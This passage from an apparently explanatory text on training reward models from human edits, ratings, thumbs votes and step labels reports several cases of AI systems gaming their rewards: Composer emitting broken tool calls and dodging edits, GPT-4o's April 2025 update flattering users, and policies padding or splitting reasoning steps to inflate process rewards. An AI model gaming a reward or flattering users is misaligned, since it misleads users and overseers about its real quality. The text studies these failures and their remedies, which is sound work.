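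The training method requires reactions to the current model's own suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests was the same, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. Builders should report the number of accepted suggestions as well as the rate, because a model can raise the rate just by making fewer suggestions.

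Rejections are also hard to record accurately. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source version of this training loop, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. This rule also counts suggestions that the user is still reading or types out by hand. Comparing rejected suggestions with what the user wrote next would identify some of those typed by hand.

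Cursor also tracks whether changes made by its coding agent, Composer, remain in the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that training on user responses increased the measure of lasting edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% in a live test. The model also found two ways to exploit the reward. The training data originally left out responses with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to produce a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote couldn't lower its reward. The team fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. They noticed the second by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and changed the reward.

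GitHub relied less on users' reactions. It first trained its edit-suggestion model on pull requests, which are finished changes that developers submit for review. The model too often suggested nothing, because finished changes leave out the intermediate steps and abandoned attempts. Training on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions worked better. GitHub then used reinforcement learning with a language model as the judge, and chose which versions to release based on how often users accepted their suggestions.

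### Checking what an edit means

People leave flaws that aren't worth the effort of fixing. Someone may correct the day in an email but leave a muddled second paragraph. Training a model to imitate the edited email then teaches it to write muddled paragraphs. Comparing the edited email with the original gives no evidence about the paragraph, because it appears in both, and a penalty based on the amount of editing treats it as acceptable. Developers can pay an expert to finish a sample of users' edits and see what the expert changes. It also helps to have some people write the text from scratch, since seeing a draft can influence what they consider normal.

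Other edits have nothing to do with the quality of the draft. For example, a user may change "Thursday" to "Friday" in an email because the meeting moved after the assistant wrote it. If an edit adds a fact that wasn't in the information the model had, the builder should exclude those words from training or ask the user why they changed them. Developers can also delete code for reasons unrelated to its quality, so it helps to compare how long the agent's code survives with how long the developer's own code survives in the same project.

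A builder can separate personal taste from general faults by asking several people to edit the same drafts. Changes that most of them make belong in a shared reward model, and the rest belong in individual user profiles. However, the three professional writers often marked the same passages for different reasons.

People also accept text they haven't read. Of the 64 people who completed Gröner and Chiou's study, 18 finished in under five minutes, too little time to read the instructions and all ten summaries. Another 16 didn't change the first summary, which the researchers took as a sign that they weren't trying.

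Suppose people who read a draft fix a wrong date 90% of the time and never change a correct one. A correct date is then ten times as likely as a wrong one to be left unchanged. If people read only half of the drafts that they accept or edit, the ratio falls to 1.8. The builder can log how long each draft was on screen to identify those accepted too quickly to have been read. In a test with volunteers, the builder can also plant a few obvious errors and count how many are left uncorrected, to estimate how strong the evidence from an unedited draft is.

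## Ratings, scores and thumbs up or down

Many people who wouldn't bother to edit an email will still rate it with stars or a thumbs up or down. They judge one trajectory by itself instead of choosing between two. A rating can show that a trajectory was unacceptable, which a plain comparison can't, but the builder has to work out what each person means by three stars.

### From a score to a reward

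The simplest method is regression, which trains the reward model to predict the score as a number and penalises the squared error. This treats scores as evenly spaced, but people's scores only give an order from worse to better. A 4 also isn't twice as good as a 2, because the numbering is arbitrary. If the same five grades ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, those scores would be 3 and 1, and the ratio would be three instead of two.

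The gaps between grades can also differ in size. Suppose one star is worth −6 to a person, three stars 0 and five stars 2. A robot that earns one star on half its trips and five on the rest has the same average score as a robot that always earns three, but its average reward is −2 instead of 0.

An ordered-logit model uses only the order of the grades. It assumes that a person perceives the trajectory's reward with some random error, and reports the grade whose range contains the result. Baur and colleagues use it as their likelihood for ratings:

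P(grade k | R) = F(ψₖ − R(ξ)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

Here ξ is the trajectory and F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The cutpoints ψ are the boundaries between grades, with −∞ below the lowest grade and +∞ above the highest. They need not be evenly spaced, and a builder can learn them together with the reward function.

Suppose a person grades the robot's trip across the rug as bad, fine or good, with cutpoints at 0 and 2. If crossing is mildly bad, its return is 1, so the probability of "fine" is F(1) − F(−1), or 0.46. The table lists the harmless, mildly bad and very bad cases in that order.

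| Grade | Likelihoods | Posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.05, 0.27, 0.88 | 0.04, 0.22, 0.74 |
| Fine | 0.22, 0.46, 0.10 | 0.28, 0.59, 0.13 |
| Good | 0.73, 0.27, 0.02 | 0.72, 0.26, 0.02 |

A grade of "fine" makes "mildly bad" the most probable case, which the comparison, the stop and the demonstration did not. A grade of "bad" gives the same posteriors as the stop, because the cutpoint for "bad" equals the return from halting. A grade in effect compares the trajectory with the person's own standard, and the cutpoint is the reward of that standard. The builder can set the cutpoint between unacceptable and acceptable to zero, which gives the rewards a natural zero that plain comparisons lack.

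A thumbs up or down rating has only one cutpoint, ψ, so the probability of a thumbs-up is F(R(ξ) − ψ). Training minimises −ln P, where P is the probability of the observed rating, as it does for comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that reward models trained as classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models on two datasets, although the labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

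Raters also differ in how strict they are. If a second person with cutpoints at 2 and 4 grades the crossing "fine", the posteriors are 0.66, 0.32 and 0.02, so the same word now suggests that the rug is harmless. A builder can learn separate cutpoints for each rater and one shared reward function, but only if the raters judge some of the same trajectories or receive trajectories at random. Otherwise the model can't distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to see bad trips.

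### Approving actions as they happen

People can also give judgments while a system is acting. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tests an early method for this, TAMER, on two computer games. A trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict the trainer's response to each action in each state, and takes the action it predicts will get the most approval. It doesn't learn from moments when the trainer presses neither key, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

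Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, but TAMER maximises only the trainer's immediate approval. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects. For example, a trainer approves of a robot's first step around a rug because it leads to the far side.

A robot that maximises the sum of a trainer's scores may never finish its task. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step back. The robot can then step back and forth forever, gaining 0.5 each time, without reaching the goal. It is therefore better to store the scores as judgments of actions than to pass them to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as rewards.

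The agent also has to work out which action a key press refers to. In one game, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, the car acts about every 0.15 seconds, faster than anyone can respond. Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. So if a press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

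In Tetris, nine people trained agents that cleared an average of 66 lines by their third game. The best automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but learned nothing in their first 500 games. In the car game, the agents trained by 19 people outperformed a tuned reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five episodes and did about as well afterwards. At least a quarter of the trainers in each game couldn't program. Approval is therefore a quick way to teach reasonable behaviour, but it limits the agent to what its trainer can recognise as good.

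### Using only the order of the ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) presents R4, a method that uses no cutpoints. R4 picks one trajectory from each grade, predicts the return of each, and ranks them by prediction. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the grades. Training uses a smooth approximation of ranking, because ordinary ranks change in jumps and so provide no gradient for training a neural network.

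Suppose a person grades halting 0, crossing the rug 1 and going around it 2. If the reward model treats crossing as harmless, it ranks halting 0, going around 1 and crossing 2. The loss is the mean squared difference between the grades and the ranks, (0² + 1² + 1²) / 3, or 0.67. The loss is also 0.67 if the model treats crossing as very bad, but zero if it treats crossing as mildly bad.

An earlier rating method required the builder to set the boundaries between grades, and it pulled every trajectory in a grade towards the same return. Kharyal and colleagues prove that this method can exclude the true reward function. Their own loss is smallest for exactly the reward functions that order the grades correctly, provided that people always grade consistently and the network can represent the true reward function.

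A method that learns only from the order of ratings can get many ordered pairs from them. If a person sorts 100 trajectories into five grades, with 20 in each, the grades imply an order for 4,000 pairs. But the loss, like that for comparisons, doesn't depend on where acceptable behaviour begins. The builder can recover that boundary by finding the predicted return that best separates trajectories with acceptable grades from the rest.

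With simulated ratings, R4 learned significantly faster than the earlier rating method and three comparison methods on three of six robot control tasks, and ended with higher returns on four. Each method received the same number of ratings or comparisons, so a person giving comparisons would have to watch twice as many trajectories. R4 also used its own schedule for requesting feedback. The researchers tested R4 without this schedule and its sampling method on three tasks, and it did about as well on two of them.

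Eight people then rated recorded trajectories in one or both of two tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. They decided how many grades to use, and the number they chose ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one trajectory in a grade. R4 still beat the earlier rating method on both tasks, and the participants rated their workload at an average of 2.05 on a seven-point scale. They did not give comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings or comparisons work better with real people.

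### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons for the same responses to find out which train better reward models. Annotators working for NVIDIA scored each of two responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained the same Llama model in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench.

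| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ignoring strength of preference | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators found the chosen response. This worked better than requiring a wider gap between the scores, the method Meta used for Llama 2, which scored 91.5 on RewardBench. Ratings and weighted comparisons did about equally well, given that RewardBench has 2,985 items and therefore a sampling error of roughly half a point. These scores are from 2024, and the results may be different for much stronger reward models.

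Ratings and pairwise preferences contained different information. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference, because a five-point scale is too coarse to record small differences. Ratings were better for judging a response in isolation. The regression model's outputs mostly stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a builder could discard every response scoring below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7, which are meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

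In this dataset, the difference between two ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90). Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found much less agreement. They recruited 26 people from one pool and had 13 rate single responses from 1 to 7 while the other 13 compared pairs. The results for 500 pairs were:

| Ratings and comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
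| Same verdict, including ties | 40.6% |
| One found a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The two methods disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. Independent verdicts would still have matched on about 33% of pairs.

Some of the disagreement must also come from ordinary differences between people. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's comparison and the verdict of three others, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. This second figure should be higher than that if format had no effect, because it compares two group verdicts, and grouping removes some of the noise. So the format probably does affect people's judgments, but by less than 59.4% suggests.

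Other results from the study support this. GPT-3.5 disagreed with itself on 58% of pairs when it both rated and compared the same responses. Scores given side by side also disagreed with scores given separately in 58% of cases, so seeing the alternative can change a judgment even on the same scale. Wang and colleagues' annotators rated and compared each pair in one sitting, and the researchers removed outlying preferences, which helps explain their much higher agreement.

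Which reward model performs better can depend on whether evaluators rate responses or compare them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the chosen responses with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the comparison-trained model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating-trained model's was 5.0. Evaluating a reward model only in the format used to train it may therefore overestimate its advantage.

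### Training on unpaired thumbs

A chatbot usually shows one response to each prompt, so most responses rated thumbs up or down have no second response to be compared with. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains a language model directly on these ratings.

It starts from the usual objective of RLHF, which is to earn reward without moving too far from the starting model π_ref. If k is the weight of the penalty for moving away, the best policy π* satisfies

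R(x, y) = k·log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + k·log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z depends only on the prompt. A trained language model π therefore has an implied reward r = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is positive if training has made the response more likely. A popular method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this implied reward, multiplied by k, into the Bradley–Terry formula. The Z terms cancel when it subtracts one response's reward from the other's, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

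With a single thumb there is nothing to subtract, so KTO needs another baseline. It takes one from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gambles. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from it. KTO's reference point z₀ is the average implied reward of the model's own responses. The values of good and bad responses are

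- good: v = λ_D·F(β(r − z₀))
- bad: v = λ_U·F(β(z₀ − r))

F is the same curve as in the ordered-logit model, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for the two kinds of label. The loss is the average of λ − v over the examples, where λ is the weight for each example's label. To save time, the method estimates z₀ by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. It replaces negative estimates with zero.

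When both weights are 1, v is the probability of the observed thumb for a person whose cutpoint is z₀, and β acts as a rationality coefficient. KTO maximises the average of these probabilities, whereas an ordinary classifier maximises the average of their logarithms. If the model gives a label probability P, the label's effect on training is proportional to P(1 − P) in KTO and to 1 − P in the classifier. These differ most when P is small. At P = 0.01, they are about 0.01 and 0.99. KTO therefore nearly ignores a thumb pressed by mistake, but it also nearly ignores a correct label that is hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to help the model learn these hard labels.

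Prospect theory also holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains KTO by arguing that a thumbs-down should have a stronger effect than a thumbs-up. The original experiments don't support this as a general rule. The default weights are equal, and the best results usually came when the good labels had 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With 9,000 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, a builder would set λ_D to 1 and λ_U to between 6 and 9. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad labels more total weight when avoiding harm, such as toxic output, matters most.

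KTO matched or beat DPO in tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. One model scored 53.5% on school mathematics after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. It still scored 50.0% when KTO used only one response from each pair. On a test of general knowledge, KTO and DPO differed by only 0.4 points. The researchers made their good and bad labels by splitting up comparison datasets, so these results don't show how KTO performs on ratings from a live product, where users choose when to vote. They expect DPO to do better when comparisons are clean and consistent.

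More recent work has extended KTO without settling how it ranks against DPO. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models, and *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. *SLIME* (2026) still cites the 2024 results to describe KTO as matching or exceeding DPO. KTO is a reasonable starting point for a builder who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but testing both methods makes sense if good pairwise comparisons are available.

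### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company said this behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

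OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs up and thumbs down from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

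Changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.3 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but the flattering answer scores 0.4 points higher on each of three new signals. If each new signal has a weight of 0.3, adding one reduces the honest answer's lead to 0.18. Adding all three puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, so reinforcement learning will favour flattery.

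OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was not an independent check. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one partly measured the same approval that the update had trained the model to get. A model that gets more thumbs up by flattering people should also do well in such a trial.

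The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that the model's behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when user trials looked good.

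OpenAI's account doesn't include results from removing only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. The company still considered the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Checking what approval measures

People who vote can differ from people who don't. Suppose 70% of users are satisfied with an honest but unwelcome answer. If 2% of satisfied users vote and 10% of dissatisfied users do, 68% of the votes will be negative. Asking a random sample of users for a rating gives a less biased estimate if most of them answer. The builder should also record how many people saw each response and limit how much a few frequent voters can affect the reward model.

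Users may also be unable to judge whether an answer is correct. A person who asks for medical advice can judge its tone at once but may never learn whether it was right. Suppose users approve of 90% of correct answers and 80% of confident wrong ones. A thumbs-up is then only 1.1 times as likely after a correct answer as after a wrong one, so it is almost no evidence of correctness. A thumbs-down is twice as likely after a wrong answer as after a correct one. A builder can measure these rates by having experts check a random sample of answers with each kind of vote. Asking users again a week later, when they know how the advice turned out, would test whether their first reaction was reliable.

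Finally, the builder should measure what else increases as the system gets better at earning approval. One way is to have the approval model choose the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 responses to each prompt, and track qualities the reward doesn't include, such as accuracy and length. To test for flattery, the builder can submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the assessments. If the essay gets more praise as the user's own, and the gap widens as the approval model chooses from more responses, the approval model is rewarding flattery.

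## Feedback on parts of a long output

A thumbs-down on a ten-paragraph answer doesn't show which paragraph was at fault. Researchers call working this out credit assignment, and it gets harder as outputs get longer. When an AI agent's run fails, a wrong tool call on turn 3 can receive the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions that followed it, as *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) points out. People can make credit assignment easier by judging parts of an output, such as a stretch of a robot's path or one step of an argument.

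Suppose a language model works through a mathematics problem in ten steps. The first six are right, the seventh contains a sign error, and the last three carry the error through to a wrong answer.

| What the person labels | Steps 1–6 | Step 7 | Steps 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Every step | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Steps up to the first error | Correct | Wrong | No label |

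If a solution has six good steps and then an error, labeling the final answer "wrong" counts against the good steps too. This partly averages out over many solutions, because good steps also appear in solutions that succeed, but few solutions to hard problems do. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with a 10% chance of introducing the first error, and any error ruins the answer. A final-answer label then carries 0.93 bits on average, and the position of the first error carries 3.05. If the chance is 30%, only 3% of solutions are right. The final-answer label then carries only 0.19 bits, because it is almost always "wrong", while the position still carries 2.85.

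*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, if the data cover enough of the possible behaviour, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step labels by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, a ten-step problem would need 100 times as much data. Collecting that many outcome labels may be worthwhile when a program checks answers for free, but not when a person has to grade each one.

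### Marking segments of a trajectory

Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, have a robot propose a trajectory, which a person then cuts into good and bad segments. Every action takes the label of its segment, with these likelihoods:

- good: P = e^(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(β·Q(s, b))
- bad: one minus that

The first formula is the one for a single step of a demonstration. If the person marks the robot's move onto the rug as bad, the posteriors for harmless, mildly bad and very bad are 0.14, 0.37 and 0.48, the same as after a demonstration of "around". The label and the demonstration are equally informative here because going around is the only sensible alternative. A robot that could move in eight directions would learn much less from a bad label on one direction.

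The formula also goes wrong when several actions are equally good. With four equally good directions, it gives each at most a 25% chance of a "good" label, although a sensible person would approve of all four. A likelihood based on how much value an action loses would avoid this.

In simulated grids, trajectories of eight actions needed two cuts on average, so two cuts produced eight labels. Cui and Niekum compared this method with asking for the best action at eight separate states. In the most complex grids, their method learned less per round at first but more per unit of effort, when one cut and one demonstrated action were counted as equal effort. That measure leaves out the time spent watching the trajectory, and a program that knew the best policy took the place of a person. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) notes that real people also need a screen to replay the trajectory and place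 the cuts.

The best length for a segment depends on the kind of feedback. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that shorter segments help greatly when people give a thumbs up or down. Suppose each step of a 24-step trajectory is worth 0.5, or −0.5 if the robot gets it wrong. The whole trajectory is worth 12, or 11 with one bad step, and the probability of a thumbs-up is above 99.99% in both cases, so the feedback gives almost no information about the bad step. In a two-step segment, one bad step lowers the reward from 1 to 0 and the probability of a thumbs-up from 73% to 50%.

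The bound on regret contains the factor e^(H·r/(2m)), where H is the number of steps, r is the largest reward per step and m is the number of segments. When H·r is 12, the factor is 403 for one segment and 1.6 for twelve. When people instead report each segment's total reward as a number, extra segments hardly help, because the number has no upper limit. Star ratings have an upper limit, so they probably behave more like thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

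A follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), found in simulations with binary labels that segments of equal length gave the lowest regret and that one very long segment was especially harmful. But people find it easier to judge natural units, such as a car's passage through one junction. A system builder could start with these units and split the longest ones.

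### Marking errors in text

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark errors in long answers to factual questions. The workers had Wikipedia passages to check the answers against. They highlighted irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and false or unverifiable statements, and noted whether each answer left out information.

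Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed about relevance on 83% of sub-sentences, about facts on 92% of sentences, and about completeness on 85% of answers. The researchers therefore trained a separate reward model for each type of error, at the level of sub-sentences, sentences and whole answers respectively. The 85% is less impressive than it looks, because 75% of the answers were incomplete. Two people who each labeled a random 75% of answers "incomplete" would have agreed on 62.5%.

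During reinforcement learning, the language model receives a reward at the end of each segment, multiplied by a weight for that type of error. For relevance, the reward is +1 for a clean sub-sentence and −1 for a flagged one. Human evaluators found fewer errors of every type in the resulting model's answers than in those of a model trained on comparisons by the same workers. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. They were better overall in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, but with 200 questions this difference could easily be due to chance.

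Separate rewards also make the trade-offs between them visible. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers grew from about 102 to 179 tokens as the model copied from the passages. When they removed the factual reward, answers shrank to 78 tokens and contained more fabricated content. A developer can adjust the reward weights to choose between short and thorough answers without collecting new labels.

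### Labelling steps of reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of step labels and final-answer labels for language models. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to school mathematics problems.

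Step labels made little difference to how well the reward models picked correct answers. When each reward model chose among 96 solutions, the chosen answer was wrong 14.1% of the time with step labels and 14.8% with final-answer labels. The model trained on final answers had learned to recognise bad steps without step labels, perhaps because checking the steps is the easiest way to predict whether the answer to a simple sum is right. Step feedback had more effect on the reasoning. Language models trained directly on final answers, without written solutions to imitate, made a reasoning error in at least 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 3.8% for the best policy trained with step labels.

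*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) collected far more labels, and on harder problems. Its dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model. In a simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution.

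A model trained on step labels is called a process reward model. This one predicts the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82, but if one of those steps falls to 0.2, the score falls to 0.17. By choosing among many sampled solutions, the model solved 78.2% of a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

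Those two reward models had different training sets. In a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, the one trained on step labels still did better, though a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato's team found no difference in final-answer accuracy because they had so few step labels. Lightman's team used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and did not train a policy against it, so they could not see whether a policy would learn to exploit it.

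### Rewards for final answers since 2025

Developers who trained policies at scale have mostly rewarded only the final answer. *ConsensusBench* (2026) calls this the dominant approach and describes process reward models as expensive, unreliable on unfamiliar steps and open to exploitation. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning with simple rules that check the answer and its format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company tried process reward models early on but dropped them because steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, and because it expected a policy to exploit any learned judge. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a policy did exploit a learned reward for helpfulness, which hurt its performance on complex reasoning.

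These reasons are strongest where a program can check the answer. Even there, a reward based only on the final answer scores a lucky guess the same as a proof. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach right answers on science questions by guessing and then verifying, and conjectures that such rewards encourage this. The conjecture still needs to be tested in a controlled training experiment.

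Work on credit assignment has moved towards agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* counts 31 methods for agents or mixed settings and 21 for reasoning alone. Agents have a greater need for finer feedback because their runs are long, but those runs are also harder to label. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that a single action is often not clearly right or wrong. For example, opening the wrong file does little harm if the agent opens the right one next. Labellers will probably agree more often about actions with lasting effects, such as deleting a file or sending a message.

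### How developers produce step labels now

Most new step labels come from programs. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a language model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. Using binary search to find the first wrong step reduces the number of steps the program has to check. In the ten-step example, it checks four steps instead of ten. It tries step 5, from which some continuations succeed, then steps 8 and 7, from which none do, and then step 6, from which some do.

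This method measures whether a solver can still succeed, not whether the step is right. If the solver repairs the sign error in 10% of continuations, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight will succeed, in which case a rule that accepts any success would label step 7 correct. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that robots have a further problem, because nobody can repeatedly reset the physical world to the same state.

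Human labels still gave the best results when *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three sources of labels on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. The model trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples did better than one trained on 860,000 examples labelled by a language model. The model trained on labels from continuations did worst, although its dataset was the largest.

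Language models label some kinds of step much better than others. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information, researchers agreed with 84% of the automatic labels in 50 runs. Agreement with a stronger model's labels, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people corrected 46 of 450 automatic labels on software tests.

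In logic and mathematics, a formal checker can replace the judge. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) gets its labels from the tools Z3 and Isabelle, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to train a model that reads proofs written in ordinary language.

Other methods need only final-answer labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats a solution as only as good as its worst step, so a wrong answer counts mainly against one step instead of all ten. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model checks each step in writing, predicts whether the final answer is right, and is rewarded only for that prediction. Careful checks make the prediction more accurate, so the model learns to check better. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a small model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, above GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus.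 The model trained on 860,000 automatically labelled examples had averaged 46.5.

This is a strong case against paying people to label steps in mathematical solutions. It doesn't apply to legal arguments or care plans, where nobody has a list of right answers to train on.

### Steps that look good and lead nowhere

A policy can earn step rewards without making progress. Early in the PRM800K project, labellers built solutions one step at a time and often got stuck in long runs of steps they labelled "neutral", meaning correct and reasonable but no closer to the answer. When choosing among finished solutions, Lightman and colleagues got the best results by counting neutral steps as correct. In reinforcement learning, the same choice would reward a policy for adding neutral steps.

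*ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies split simple operations into many tiny ones when part of the reward is the share of correct steps. In the ten-step example, splitting each of the six correct steps into five raises the share from 0.60 to 0.88 (30 of 34 steps), with the same wrong answer. Without rules on format, policies also appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the reward model gave the maximum score. Without a penalty on the number of steps, they could collapse the whole solution into one step. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites other studies in which padding and extreme brevity also appeared, with no gain in accuracy.

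One remedy is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success. Suppose the chance is 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after step six and 0 after step seven. Steps one to six earn 0.3 in total, however finely the policy splits them, and step seven earns −0.8. A step that doesn't change the chance earns nothing. Jia and colleagues prove that a reward of this form, which compares a step's value with the average for some policy, can be an optimal process reward. If the estimates are right, the total reward depends only on the chance of success at the start and end of the solution. A policy can still exploit a step whose chance of success the reward model overestimates.

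Wu and colleagues used the same idea to make GPT-2 less toxic. The reward for each sentence was the drop in a toxicity score when the model added it, so the rewards for a whole text added up to a single score given at the end, apart from a constant. Toxicity fell to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for the single score. Better credit assignment probably explains most of the difference, though the two runs also used different penalties for moving away from the original model.

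### Turning a critique into a training signal

A written critique can locate a fault and explain it. For example, a user might respond to the earlier email, "I hope you are well. The meeting has moved to Thursday", with "Skip the greeting, and it's Friday."

A builder can use a language model to turn this comment into training data. The model can attach each complaint to the words it concerns, which gives span labels for the greeting and for "Thursday". It can convert the comment into a score, such as two out of five, which is easy to combine with ordinary ratings but doesn't record where the faults are. Or it can revise the email to address the complaints, and the builder can treat the revision as preferred to the draft, as with a user's own rewrite. Wu and colleagues describe earlier systems that generate several revisions, pick the best with a reward model, and fine-tune on it. A revision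 may introduce new faults, so the user should see it before it becomes training data.

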